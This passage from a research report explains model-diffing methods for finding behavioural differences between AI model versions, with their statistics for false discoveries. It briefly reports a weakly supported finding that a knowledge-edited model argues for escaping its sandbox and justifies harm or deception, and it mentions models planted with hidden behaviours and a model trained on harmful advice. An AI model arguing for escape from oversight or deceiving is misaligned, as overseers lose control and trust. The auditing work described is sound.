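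The proposer, OpenAI's GPT-5, read 20 completions from each model and described the differences in up to 100 words. It was instructed to focus more on content than style. For the group of actors, it wrote that the original model described people as entertainers and listed their roles, with some factual errors. It wrote that the edited model described them as exiles, prisoners or victims of assassination, often with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) examines an alternative in which a sparse autoencoder supplies the proposals.

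A cheaper model, Alibaba's Qwen3, scored held-out completions from 0 to 100 without being told which model had written them. It scored 200 completions for each knowledge-editing hypothesis, half from each of the two models being compared. The AUC for the hypothesis about actors was 0.877.

The next step is a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the scores together and calculates how often chance alone would separate the two models' scores so well. If the hypothesis were useless, the AUC would vary around 0.5 with a standard error of about

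$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{3N}}$$

where $N$ is the total number of judgments. With 200 judgments this is 0.041, so an AUC of 0.877 lies about nine standard errors above chance.

A hypothesis with a lower score might pass by luck, especially if there are many others. Testing 135 useless hypotheses at the 5% level would produce about seven false alarms. To limit these, Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

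$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M}\,q$$

Here $i$ is the p-value's place in the order and $q$ is the false discovery rate the researchers will tolerate, which is 5%. That hypothesis passes, as do all those with smaller p-values. The threshold becomes more lenient as the number of real differences grows. If only one of 135 hypotheses passes, its p-value must be below 0.0004, which requires an AUC of about 0.64 with 200 judgments. If 41 pass, the weakest of them needs a p-value below about 0.015, which requires an AUC of about 0.59. Madras and colleagues also control the false discovery rate when they use software to search for behaviours.

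When the judge applied the hypothesis about actors to completions from other groups of prompts, the AUC fell to 0.555. The hypothesis describes actors who become dissidents, so it is of little use for judging, for example, a sentence about a religious denomination.

In the last step, GPT-5 read all the validated hypotheses and grouped them into themes. It cited 30 hypotheses, from three prompt banks, as evidence that the edited model kept drifting towards the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union. The tendency was therefore much more general than one would guess from an AUC of 0.555. Pope and colleagues think it spread from the inserted facts.

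API charges averaged about $0.09 per hypothesis, or roughly $18 for the 200 hypotheses in one full comparison across the three prompt banks. These figures exclude the cost of running the two models being compared.

### Planted personas

To check the procedure against a known difference, Pope and colleagues used two copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and told one of them to answer like someone with a given trait, such as belief in Hinduism or support for gun rights. They tested 36 personas this way, with four runs each. For each persona, they counted only the prompts written to test the other 35.

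One prompt asked whether the model would say that attraction to people of the same gender is natural and OK. The ordinary copy said yes and appealed to current science. The copy with the Hindu persona wrote about the Vedas and dharma. GPT-5 concluded from a set of such answers that the second copy "answers through a Hindu-dharma lens". Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared every hypothesis with the planted persona, counted this as a match.

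On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses in a run passed the statistical test. Their mean AUC was 0.94 on held-out responses to the group of prompts used to generate the hypotheses, and 0.88 on responses to other groups. In all 144 runs, at least one hypothesis matched the persona.

That perfect record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if every description were wrong, a checker that mistakenly reported a match 5% of the time would report at least one among 35 hypotheses in 83% of runs. The average is more convincing, since 65% of the unrelated groups of prompts led to a match. Two of the researchers also labelled 60 hypotheses by hand. One agreed with Gemini on 83% of them and the other on 77%, and the two agreed with each other on 77%.

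Nearly all the hypotheses that did not match the persona passed the statistical test too. They usually described something related but less specific, and their average AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that matched. A developer who did not know the persona could have used only this modest difference in AUC to guess which hypotheses described the actual change.

Some personas were much harder to recover than others. A wish to influence the world could be recovered from 88% of the unrelated groups of prompts, but opposition to LGBTQ rights from only 10%, probably because the model tended to avoid expressing it. Support for gun rights (46%) and atheism (48%) seemed to need prompts on related subjects. Prompts about LGBTQ rights were among the most revealing. They brought out 87% of the other personas, perhaps because people with very different beliefs have something distinctive to say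 on the subject.

A persona set by a prompt is easy to detect because the instruction applies to every answer. The Hindu persona, for example, could bring up dharma in reply to almost anything. A side effect of further training may appear in only a small share of answers and on only a few subjects, which would make it harder to detect.

### Three real changes to a model

Pope and colleagues then compared models before and after three kinds of change that developers make in practice. The first was reasoning distillation, in which DeepSeek had trained Llama 3.1 8B on many examples of worked reasoning from its larger model R1. The second was knowledge editing, the ten-question change to Llama 3 8B. The third was unlearning, in which other researchers had trained Llama 2 7B to forget Harry Potter while leaving everything else intact.

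They used three prompt banks. Persona has 135 categories of trait or belief, with 1,000 statements for each. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and BOLD has the openings of Wikipedia sentences. Each group of prompts produced one hypothesis, and the results are averages over three runs:

| Change | Prompt bank | Hypotheses validated | AUC within the group | AUC across groups |
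|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | Persona | 108 of 135 | 0.740 | 0.686 |
| | BOLD | 25.3 of 50 | 0.703 | 0.636 |
| | TruthfulQA | 12.7 of 15 | 0.707 | 0.661 |
| Knowledge editing | Persona | 41 of 135 | 0.626 | 0.571 |
| | BOLD | 37.3 of 50 | 0.709 | 0.608 |
| | TruthfulQA | 12.7 of 15 | 0.705 | 0.681 |
| Unlearning | Persona | 0 of 135 | – | – |
| | BOLD | 10 of 50 | 0.588 | 0.551 |
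| | TruthfulQA | 0.7 of 15 | 0.578 | 0.536 |

The AUCs are for validated hypotheses only. They are well below the 0.94 for planted personas, which confirms that the personas were easier to detect.

Reasoning distillation had the broadest effects. The distilled model worked through questions step by step. It also described itself as an AI without goals or feelings and favoured human oversight, whereas the original model told anecdotes, posed as a person and sometimes endorsed harm. Pope and colleagues consider this change in values less obvious than the step-by-step reasoning. They suggest that the distilled model acquired it from R1, which DeepSeek had trained heavily on human feedback.

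### The same prompts with a different scoring rule

The Persona bank was designed as a benchmark. It is usually scored by asking a model whether it would say a given statement and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. Pope and colleagues also scored the models this way, so a fixed benchmark can be compared directly with an open-ended search over the same statements.

Knowledge editing changed the benchmark scores by an average of only about 1.5 percentage points across the 135 categories, yet an average of 41 hypotheses passed when the models answered the same statements in their own words. On neuroticism, for example, the yes/no score changed by half a point. According to the hypothesis for that category, the original model answered with sympathy and personal stories, while the edited one cited diagnoses and named psychological scales. This hypothesis had an AUC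 of 0.729. Many other hypotheses described the same shift towards questionnaires and test items, which may be due to the question-and-answer format of the ten edits.

Similarly, the yes/no score for narcissism rose by only 3.6 points after reasoning distillation, but the judge could tell the models apart with an AUC of 0.900 because the distilled model analysed the statements instead of bluntly accepting or rejecting them. Across all categories, the size of the change in the yes/no score was almost uncorrelated with the AUC.

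In these cases the prompts brought out differences that the scoring rule discarded. This supports the earlier suggestion that developers should rerun old benchmarks' prompts and compare the full answers. The yes/no scores are still accurate, because they measure how far a model agrees with a statement, and the edited model's agreement had hardly changed.

The figure of 41 is less reliable than the contrast it illustrates. The number of validated hypotheses had a standard deviation of 12 across the three runs, and it also depends on the judge. When Pope and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge and varied other settings, between 9 and 29 of the 135 hypotheses passed, with the fewest passing under the settings closest to the main experiment. A less able judge misses real differences, so the hypotheses that failed may still be true. But developers can use the number of validated hypotheses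 to measure how much a model has changed only if they keep the same judge.

### What unlearning revealed about prompts and sample size

None of the 135 Persona hypotheses passed after unlearning. Pope and colleagues regard this as correct behaviour, since a method prone to false positives would have reported some differences. This result is encouraging, but the method may have missed a real difference. The yes/no score on statements about utilitarianism fell by 8.9 points, and GPT-5 had written that the original model was more straightforwardly utilitarian. That hypothesis agreed with the benchmark result but failed with an AUC of 0.543.

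That AUC is about what a real difference of this size would produce, since a gap of 8.9 points in a yes-or-no label corresponds to an AUC of 0.544. The difficulty was the number of judgments, which was 400 for each unlearning hypothesis. Pope and colleagues give a formula for planning how many a test needs:

$$N \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{3\,(\mathrm{AUC} - 0.5)^2}$$

Detecting an AUC of 0.544 with 80% power takes a little over 1,000 judgments if one hypothesis is tested alone, and about 3,000 with the strictest correction for 135 tests. The fixed benchmark was more sensitive on this subject because it tested exactly the right question 1,000 times and used the probabilities directly, which avoided noise from sampling and from a judge.

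The pipeline suits differences that affect a large share of responses. Telling compliment rates of 5% and 7% apart took about 4,400 responses in total, eleven times as many as the judge read for any hypothesis here. The proposer is even more limited, because it can only describe behaviour that appears in the responses it reads. If a new behaviour appears in 1% of responses, a sample of 20 has an 82% chance of missing it.

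The results for unlearning were different on BOLD, where an average of ten of the 50 hypotheses passed. The altered model more often left blanks, gave vague answers and got facts wrong, although the effect was mild and no AUC exceeded 0.644. None of the hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter. Unlearning one set of names and facts had apparently damaged the model's knowledge of others, and this showed in its responses to prompts about real people and institutions but not to prompts about values.

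A developer with only the Persona bank would have concluded that unlearning had no side effects. The designer's-notice argument therefore applies to this method in a weaker form, since nobody has to name the behaviour in advance but somebody must still choose prompts that bring it out. A varied bank helps, as the results for personas also suggest. Pope and colleagues propose that future software adapt its prompts as it runs, focusing on areas where the models seem to differ. Their prompts also covered only single exchanges with short answers, so a difference that emerges over a long conversation would not have appeared.

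### What a validated hypothesis establishes

A hypothesis passes if it helps the judge guess which model wrote a response, so one that contains several claims can pass even if only one of them is accurate. One hypothesis was that the edited model mixes religion with self-help marketing, occasionally quotes hate speech and sometimes endorses global influence. It had an AUC of 0.607. The marketing language alone might explain that score, so the result does not show that hate speech became more common.

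Pope and colleagues also shortened some hypotheses by hand and tested the summaries. For the hypothesis about narcissism, the AUC fell from 0.900 to 0.746. The summary evidently left out some details that had helped the judge, so a reader who saw only the summary could be mistaken about what distinguished the models.

The most alarming claims about knowledge editing rest on some of the weakest hypotheses. One hypothesis was that the edited model was more likely to describe a sandbox, a closed environment in which developers test AI systems, as imprisonment and to argue for escape. Its AUC was 0.584, close to the minimum for a validated hypothesis in that experiment. On responses to other groups of prompts, the AUC was 0.492, no better than chance. Hypotheses this close to the threshold are also the most likely to fail under a different judge. GPT-5 nevertheless combined several of them into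 the theme that the edited model was more willing to endorse dominance and to justify harm or deception. The procedure does not test the themes themselves, although Pope and colleagues name this as a next step.

A developer worried about the sandbox finding could test it separately, using only the hypothesis that the edited model argues for escape more often. The judge would need a new set of held-out responses, large enough to detect a small difference. Even a clear result would not explain why ten factual edits had this effect. To investigate that, the developer could apply the edits one at a time and repeat the comparison after each.

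## What the discovery methods find and miss when compared

A method can find many real differences between two models and still miss others. Running a second method on the same responses can reveal some of what the first missed. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods in this way. Both need only the models' text, so outsiders can use them on commercial models. In one, a language model reads the responses and describes how they differ. The other uses a sparse autoencoder to identify concepts that appear more often in one model's responses.

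### Reading responses and counting concepts

Both methods started from the same material. Kempf and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and collected one response to each prompt from each model. The reading method, a relative of VibeCheck, then has four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the two responses to a prompt and lists their differences, such as "Model A is more verbose".
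2. Software replaces the models' names with a placeholder and groups the descriptions by meaning, so that all remarks about verbosity end up together.
3. Gemini summarises each group as one hypothesis.
4. Software attributes the hypothesis to whichever model most of the remarks named. It discards the group if that model accounts for less than 65% of them.

The counting method comes from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025). It passes every model's responses through the same "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B. A sparse autoencoder breaks the reader's internal activity into about 61,500 labelled features, and the software records which features each response activates. If a feature for clarifying questions is active in 30% of one model's responses and 10% of the other's, the difference is 20 percentage points. A language model then writes new labels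 for the features with the largest differences, up to 200, and merges those labels into a short list of hypotheses.

Jiang and colleagues used it to compare Grok-4 with nine other leading models. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often and invited further conversation 46 percentage points more often. For example, one riddle described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the story had no basket and answered several versions of the question.

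The method can also track a trend across releases. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, each generation of OpenAI's models discussed trade-offs more often than the last, and with GPT-4.1 the models began to end responses with personalised offers of further help.

In these experiments, counting features cost between an eighth and a half as much as having a language model read everything, partly because the software can store a response's features and reuse them in later comparisons. Jiang and colleagues also found that counting features produced hypotheses with larger differences in frequency. The advantage was clearest when they compared one model with many others.

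### Why hypotheses are hard to rank

A large difference in frequency is not the only thing that makes a hypothesis useful. Kempf and colleagues argue that this measure mixes up how often a behaviour occurs with how reliably it distinguishes the models. To separate the two, they have a judge read both responses to each of 500 held-out prompts, in random order, and say which one fits the hypothesis better, or that neither does. The judge does not know which model the hypothesis names. Let $J_i$ be 1 if the judge picks that model on prompt $i$, $-1$ if it picks the other and 0 if it picks neither. With $n$ prompts, the frequency and accuracy of hypothesis $h$ are

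$$f(h) = \frac{\#\{i : J_i \neq 0\}}{n} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{acc}(h) = \frac{\#\{i : J_i = 1\}}{\#\{i : J_i \neq 0\}}$$

The share of correct picks minus the share of wrong ones, which corresponds to the older measure, equals $f(h)\,(2\,\mathrm{acc}(h) - 1)$. Here are three hypotheses that the reading method produced about a model trained on risky financial advice:

| The trained model ... | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score |
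|---|---|---|---|
| gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 3.4 |
| gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 73.0 |
| often makes up facts | 39.1% | 71.3% | 16.7 |

Harmful advice ranks last on the combined score, far below short answers. But that hypothesis applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%), and the judge picked the right model on all 17. If the hypothesis were useless, the chance of this would be about 1 in 131,000. A hypothesis that applied to all 500 prompts, with the judge picking the right model on 51.7% of them, would also score 3.4, but a useless hypothesis would do at least that well more than a fifth of the time.

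The AUC has the same weakness. If we count each "neither" as half a correct guess, the harmful-advice hypothesis scores 0.517, barely above chance. Reporting frequency and accuracy separately avoids this, but developers must still decide whether a rare harm matters more than a common change in style.

Kempf and colleagues add three measures. The acceptance rate is the share of hypotheses that the judge confirms on the responses that produced them, so a low rate suggests the method proposes differences that do not exist. The other two are interestingness and abstraction level, which three language models rate from 1 to 5. A hypothesis about punctuation is at the bottom of the abstraction scale, and one about how a model reasons or handles uncertainty is near the top.

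### A model trained on risky financial advice

The model in the table is a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. Other researchers had already found that training a model on narrow bad advice can make it harmful on unrelated subjects too, so Kempf and colleagues knew what the methods should find. Both methods detected the harm. The counting method's output described it as advice "presented as a simplified or overly confident solution". It also showed that the trained model used more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encouraged harmful actions.

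The reading method benefited from seeing all 1,000 pairs of responses. At a frequency of 3.4%, about 34 of those pairs would show the harmful advice. Pope and colleagues' proposer reads 20 pairs, and a random 20 would have an even chance of including none with that advice.

Only the reading method found that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The counting method probably missed this partly because it records whether a feature appears anywhere in a response, and length is not tied to a particular word. Longer responses also give every feature more chances to appear, so a large difference in length can produce many smaller differences that seem unrelated. Counting tokens would have revealed the change immediately, so it makes sense to run simple counts before either method.

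This test also shows how much the measures depend on wording. The reading method's plain statement about harmful advice scored 2.67 for interestingness. The counting method's version, which called the advice counter-intuitive, potentially harmful and overly confident, scored 4.33, although raters were told not to reward writing style. The odd hypothesis about connecting words also scored 4.33. The counting method's broader wording also raised the frequency from 3.4% to 17.2%, although the models and responses were the same.

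### The planted trait that neither method found

The second test used a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to assume its user is a woman. Neither method found this assumption, but both found real side effects of the training. Both found that the trained model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself, and the reading method also found that it made up more facts.

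Kempf and colleagues investigated why the methods had missed the trait. The trait did appear when they asked questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?", so the training had worked. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring it out. They sampled 200 new responses to each of those 57 prompts from both models. Fewer than 7% of the responses assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A set of 513 suitable prompts gave a similar result.

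The judge was also inconsistent. It treated the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one answer about packing for Morocco, and as neutral cultural advice in another. But the responses did not differ measurably, so a better judge would not have helped either method. A short benchmark of questions about clothes and dating would probably have detected the trait at once, if its designer had already suspected it.

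### Two releases of the same Gemini model

In the third test, which had no planted answer, Kempf and colleagues compared the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025. Both methods found changes that Google had not documented. The preview used more tables, headings and mathematical notation, while the stable version wrote in a more conversational, narrative style. By direct count, tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's responses and 13.9% of the preview's, and typeset equations in 5.2% and 11.1% respectively.

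A user could not tell from one table that the model had changed, but a benchmark could easily measure the shift. The formula used earlier for compliments gives a sample size of about 57 responses from each model to detect the difference in tables, and about 330 to detect the difference in equations. A few lines of code could count the tables and equations without an LLM judge.

The hypotheses about the Gemini releases were less reliable than those about the specially trained models. Their accuracy averaged 63% for the reading method and 72% for the counting method, where guessing would give 50%. With the specially trained models, both methods averaged more than 87%. These figures cover only hypotheses that the judge had accepted, so they do not penalise a method for its rejected proposals, of which the reading method usually had fewer.

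Overall, the two methods scored about the same on accuracy, frequency and interestingness, and differed mainly in abstraction. The reading method produced the description that the preview "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the counting method showed that it used more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table in plain text. Jiang and colleagues found counting superior, but the two results do not necessarily conflict. Jiang and colleagues used a simpler reading method and a measure that rewards large differences in frequency, and they found the clearest advantage for counting when comparing many models. Kempf and colleagues had also altered the counting method to take account of the prompt.

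The raters gave the hypotheses about tables the lowest possible score for interestingness. But a company that displays Gemini's answers in a program that cannot show tables might care a great deal about these hypotheses, and the raters could not know that. Their scores estimate what a typical researcher might want to read about, so developers with a particular product in mind should not use them to decide which findings to discard.

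### Agents that write their own prompts

Both methods in the test with the female-user trait relied on a fixed set of prompts, which limited them. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a more flexible approach, in which a language model acts as an investigator. The investigator writes a prompt, requests up to five responses from each model, forms a hypothesis and writes more prompts to test it, for up to ten rounds. It is instructed to assume the models are identical unless it finds strong evidence that they differ. The team ran it from 50 starting points for each pair of models.

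Some of its findings would be very hard for users to notice. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ended every response with an invisible line break, even when told not to. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always made the hero a man and often called him Elias Thorne, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the sex and the name. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons or violence, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only when the user mentioned self-harm.

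Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, selected these as the most interesting of nearly 50 findings for each pair, and the team confirmed them only with spot checks. The agent also has only five responses to each prompt, so it can detect only large differences.

To test the agent against known answers, the team gave one copy of a model a secret instruction that applied only under a certain condition, such as replying in French when the prompt was under 30 words. In that case, the agent reported that the model replied in French to English prompts of less than about 175 characters, which earned full marks. The agent was generally better at identifying the behaviour than the condition. It had the most difficulty when the condition was that the prompt contained spelling mistakes, because none of the 50 starting points had any. In one such case, the hidden behaviour was British spelling, but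 the agent reported a difference in how the models answered "Are you Gemini?".

The team also checked whether the agent needed two models. They altered one model so that it switched its usual indentation in Python code, from four spaces to two or the other way round, whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. An agent that could compare two models noticed the indentation, but not its connection with animals. An agent that saw only the altered model reported instead that the model named all its dogs and cats Barnaby. Both indentation styles are normal, so only a comparison could reveal the change, and people who use a single assistant have nothing to compare it with.

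The agent also failed to find the female-user trait, although it could have asked what to wear to a wedding. It found that the trained model wrote shorter answers with less formatting and identified itself as an AI less often. Google DeepMind attributes this failure to the trained model, because its side effects are more noticeable than the trait. That is a fair objection to using the model to test discovery methods, but real updates also change several things at once, so an agent that stops at the most visible change may miss a more important one.

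### Text that one model predicts better

Other methods compare material besides the models' answers. *BehaviorBox*, by Tjuatja and Neubig, measures how well two models predict existing text. The researchers took about 80 million words from web pages, books, academic papers and computer code. For each word, they recorded the probability each model gave it and a list of numbers representing its meaning in context. They trained a sparse autoencoder on this data to find groups of similarly used words that one model predicted better than the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then described the groups, and the researchers corrected or discarded its poorer descriptions.

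The number of groups had little to do with the models' average performance. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size had almost the same perplexity, but comparing them produced more groups than any other comparison. OLMo was better at predicting semicolons and commas, for example, and Llama was better at predicting quotation marks and tabs. The chat version of Llama 2 7B had much worse perplexity than the version without chat training, but it predicted better in 17 of the 26 groups that distinguished them.

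A model that predicts a pattern well will not necessarily write it often. To check this, Tjuatja and Neubig chose eight strings of characters from their results for the 13-billion-parameter models and counted them in 500 texts by each model. Six of the eight were significantly more common in the text of the model that predicted them better. The string "morrow", from the old spelling "to-morrow", did not occur in these texts. In a larger sample of 5,000 texts, it occurred 20 times in Llama's writing and never in OLMo's. The method had pointed to a difference too rare to appear in the first sample, although 20 occurrences is a small number and some may come from the same text.

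Kempf and colleagues tried another method based on probabilities. They looked for points in a response where the two Gemini releases disagreed most strongly about the next token, then had each model continue from there 20 times. In a reply about anniversary messages, one model always continued with a heading and the other always used bold type. The method found many disagreements, but most concerned formatting or minor wording. By contrast, *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that comparing token probabilities can reveal hidden training objectives that the outputs alone do not show.

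### Agents that investigate alike and disagree

When a model works as an agent, its final answer is only a small part of what it does. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) presents software that divides agents' runs into individual steps and sorts these into categories, such as reading a file or recovering from an error. This gives each run a profile of how often each behaviour occurred. Dar used the software to compare Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The agents had to decide which of 2,737 warnings from programs that scan code for security flaws were genuine.

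The warning affected an agent's behaviour more than the model did. On a scale where 1 means the same mix of behaviours, average similarity was 0.58 for two different models working on the same warning and 0.29 for one model working on two different warnings. Pairs of models that reached opposite verdicts on a warning were only 0.022 less similar than pairs that agreed. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three configuration files in the same order, but one judged the warning genuine and the other dismissed it.

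Comparing only these profiles would therefore miss most of the disagreement over verdicts, which a benchmark would record by scoring the answers. It might also make the models seem more alike than they are, because a profile shows how often an agent read files but not how it interpreted them. But the steps reveal habits that the verdicts do not. More than halfway through a run, Claude had indicated which way it was leaning in about half of the sampled cases, compared with about a sixth for Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek sometimes drew conclusions from a search that had failed or found nothing, which Claude almost never did. Someone supervising these agents might care about such habits even if the agents' scores were equal.

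Comparing the agents also raised doubts about the benchmark. All four models were marked wrong on 574 warnings, whereas independent errors would have produced about 120 such cases. Nearly half of the 574 came from one software project, and the code that the agents cited there does look vulnerable. The benchmark's answers may therefore be wrong in some of those cases.

### Estimating what the methods miss

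Frequency, accuracy and the other measures apply only to differences that a method has reported, so they cannot show how many it missed, as Kempf and colleagues acknowledge. Running two methods gives a minimum number of misses for each, because any real difference that only one reports was missed by the other. In the financial-advice test, the counting method missed at least the sevenfold change in length. But neither method found the assumption about users' gender, so even when two methods agree, they may both have missed something important.

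Researchers can calculate a method's success rate if they plant the differences it is meant to find. Kempf and colleagues planted too few for this; one was found and one was missed. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Researchers still have to separate the planted behaviour from the side effects of planting it, and a method that reports the side effects has not necessarily made a mistake.

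A high success rate would be most informative about differences like the planted ones. People can only plant behaviours they have thought of, so a collection of planted behaviours, like a benchmark, misses the ones nobody thought of. Using real pairs of models avoids that problem, but nobody has a complete list of their differences to check the results against.

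## How many reported differences are false, and how to limit them

Discovery methods can report differences that do not exist, and larger searches produce more false reports. Suppose software proposes 1,000 hypotheses about how two models differ, all of them false, and tests each on held-out data at the 5% significance level. About 50 will pass by chance. Held-out data does not prevent this, because each test still has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

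In practice, some hypotheses are true. If the software also proposes 100 true ones and the tests have 80% power, about 80 of those pass. The software then reports about 130 differences, of which 50, or 38%, are false. With only 10 true hypotheses, about 8 would pass, and 86% of the reported differences would be false even though each test uses a 5% significance level.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg rule

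The false discovery rate describes the list as a whole. If a method reports $R$ differences and $V$ of them are false, then

$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

The false discovery rate (FDR) is an average over runs, and a run that reports nothing counts as having no false findings. An FDR of 10% could mean that one in ten findings is false in every run, or that every finding is correct in nine runs out of ten and every finding is false in the tenth.

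A short list shows how the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, which Pope and colleagues used to validate their hypotheses, keeps the FDR below a chosen level. With a level of 5% and ten hypotheses, the p-value at rank $i$ has a limit of $0.05 \times i/10$:

| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.042 | 0.030 |

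The other four p-values are 0.20 or more and exceed their limits. The last p-value within its limit is at rank 4, so the first four hypotheses pass, including the third, even though its p-value exceeds its own limit. Testing each hypothesis separately at 5% would accept six. The Bonferroni correction, which requires each p-value to be below 0.05/10, would accept only two. It misses more true differences because it has a stricter aim, which is to limit the chance of reporting even one false difference.

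Wang and Ramdas (2020) explain in *False discovery rate control with e-values* that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively related in a particular sense. If the tests may be related in any way, the proven limit on the false discovery rate is larger by a factor of $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1M$ for $M$ hypotheses. With 135 hypotheses the factor is about 5.5, so an analyst who sets a 5% target is guaranteed only a rate of at most about 27%. Dividing the target by this factor restores the guarantee but makes the analyst less likely to detect real differences. Hypotheses about the same models often overlap or conflict, and an investigator who chooses what to test next after seeing the latest results makes the tests depend on one another in ways that are hard to describe.

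### How often investigators are wrong

Madras and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measured how many false findings language models produce when they search for behaviours and rely on their own judgement. They define behaviour discovery as the search for patterns, meaning predictive relationships between prompts and responses. An image generator would show a pattern if it drew orange cats more often when asked for a docile cat than when asked for an aggressive one, whereas a single picture of an orange cat would be only an example.

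Their investigators worked on five tasks, with a budget of 400 to 900 queries per run:

- **Word count.** For which dishes does a model write a shorter recipe in English than in French? This is unusual, so a hypothesis had to beat a baseline of 10% of pairs.
- **Hedging.** On which contested topics does a model use no hedging words in more than 33% of its answers?
- **Cats.** When does an image generator favour orange cats, although the prompt names no colour?
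- **Handedness.** When does it favour right-handed people, although the prompt does not mention handedness?
- **Symmetry.** Given the left half of a pattern, when does an image model complete the mirror image more or less often than 90% of the time?

Each task concerns a single model, so the results are only indirect evidence about comparisons between two models. But the risk is similar, because in both cases an investigator may generalise from a few striking responses.

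The researchers had no list of true behaviours to check against, so they tested whether each reported difference could be replicated. They gave each hypothesis to a new agent that had not seen the original search, and told it to test the hypothesis objectively and try to disprove it. The agent collected responses to 100 new queries and ran a statistical test. One way to estimate the false discovery rate (FDR) is to count every finding with a p-value above 0.05 as false, but this can count small real differences as false. For example, if the true rate of a behaviour is 15% and the baseline is 10%, a test with 100 queries will miss the difference more than half the time.

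The researchers therefore relied mainly on the Storey estimator. When a finding is false, its p-value in the replication should be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of all false findings should have p-values above 0.5. True findings rarely do. Counting the p-values above 0.5 and doubling the result therefore estimates the number of false findings:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{FDR}} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{2 \times \#\{p_i > 0.5\}}{R}\right)$$

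Doubling the number of findings with p-values above 0.5 gives an estimate of how many are false, so if three of ten findings are above 0.5, the estimate is six. This can be too high, because a claim that is badly wrong will nearly always have a p-value close to 1, and doubling then counts it twice. The two estimates mostly agreed on average, though they differed on particular tasks.

The five methods below reported findings without any statistical test. The figures are average FDRs from the Storey estimator:

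| Method | How it searches | Text tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Asks the model to describe its own behaviour | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Uniform probing | Spreads prompts evenly over fixed categories | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Repeated-sample probing | Takes several responses per prompt in fewer categories | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Adaptive red teaming | Writes edge cases in batches, each based on the last | 0.45 | 0.51 |
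| Investigator agent | Keeps a log of all responses and plans from it | 0.27 | 0.53 |

Even for the best method, the rate of false findings averaged about 0.4 across all the tasks. Asking a model about itself was the least reliable method on text, with more than nine in ten of its findings false. Methods that adapted their prompts to earlier responses did better on text, but on images all five were wrong more than half the time.

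The individual FDRs behind these averages range from 0.08 to 1.00. Changing the language model that ran the search could greatly lower one method's FDR and raise another's. On the recipe task, adaptive red teaming had an FDR of 0.83 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.08 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the investigator agent had an FDR of 0.19 with Gemini and 0.45 with Claude. These results don't support a simple rule for choosing a model, though more capable models might make fewer errors.

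Many of the false claims were plausible. One investigator agent reported that OpenAI's gpt-image-2 completed half-hidden Chinese characters less than 90% of the time because it failed to mirror their complex strokes. In the replication, the model succeeded 95 times out of 100. A similar claim about stacks of several characters replicated, with 70 successes out of 100, but a reader could not tell from the wording which of the two claims was true.

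### Evidence that accumulates across batches

An investigator may want to test a hypothesis on a small batch of responses, then use the result to decide whether to collect more. Ordinary p-values are awkward for this. For instance, multiplying the p-values from two batches does not give a valid p-value, because the product falls below 0.05 about 20% of the time when there is no effect.

E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a number $E \ge 0$ whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis, that there is no effect, is true. It is like the money a gambler has after betting $1 against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If there is no effect, the gambler does not profit on average and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of turning $1 into $20, so a large e-value is evidence of an effect.

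Madras and colleagues convert each batch's p-value with a formula from *E-values* (2019):

$$E = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}$$

The analyst fixes $\kappa$, a number between 0 and 1, in advance. When there is no effect, $p$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the average e-value is $\int_0^1 \kappa p^{\kappa-1}\,dp = 1$, as the definition requires.

With $\kappa = 0.5$, p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.25 from three batches become e-values of 5, 2.5 and 1, which multiply to give combined evidence of 12.5. Multiplication is valid because each batch contains new responses. If there is no effect, multiplying by the next batch's e-value cannot increase the combined evidence on average, whatever the earlier results were. This remains true if the investigator decides whether to run another batch after seeing the last one.

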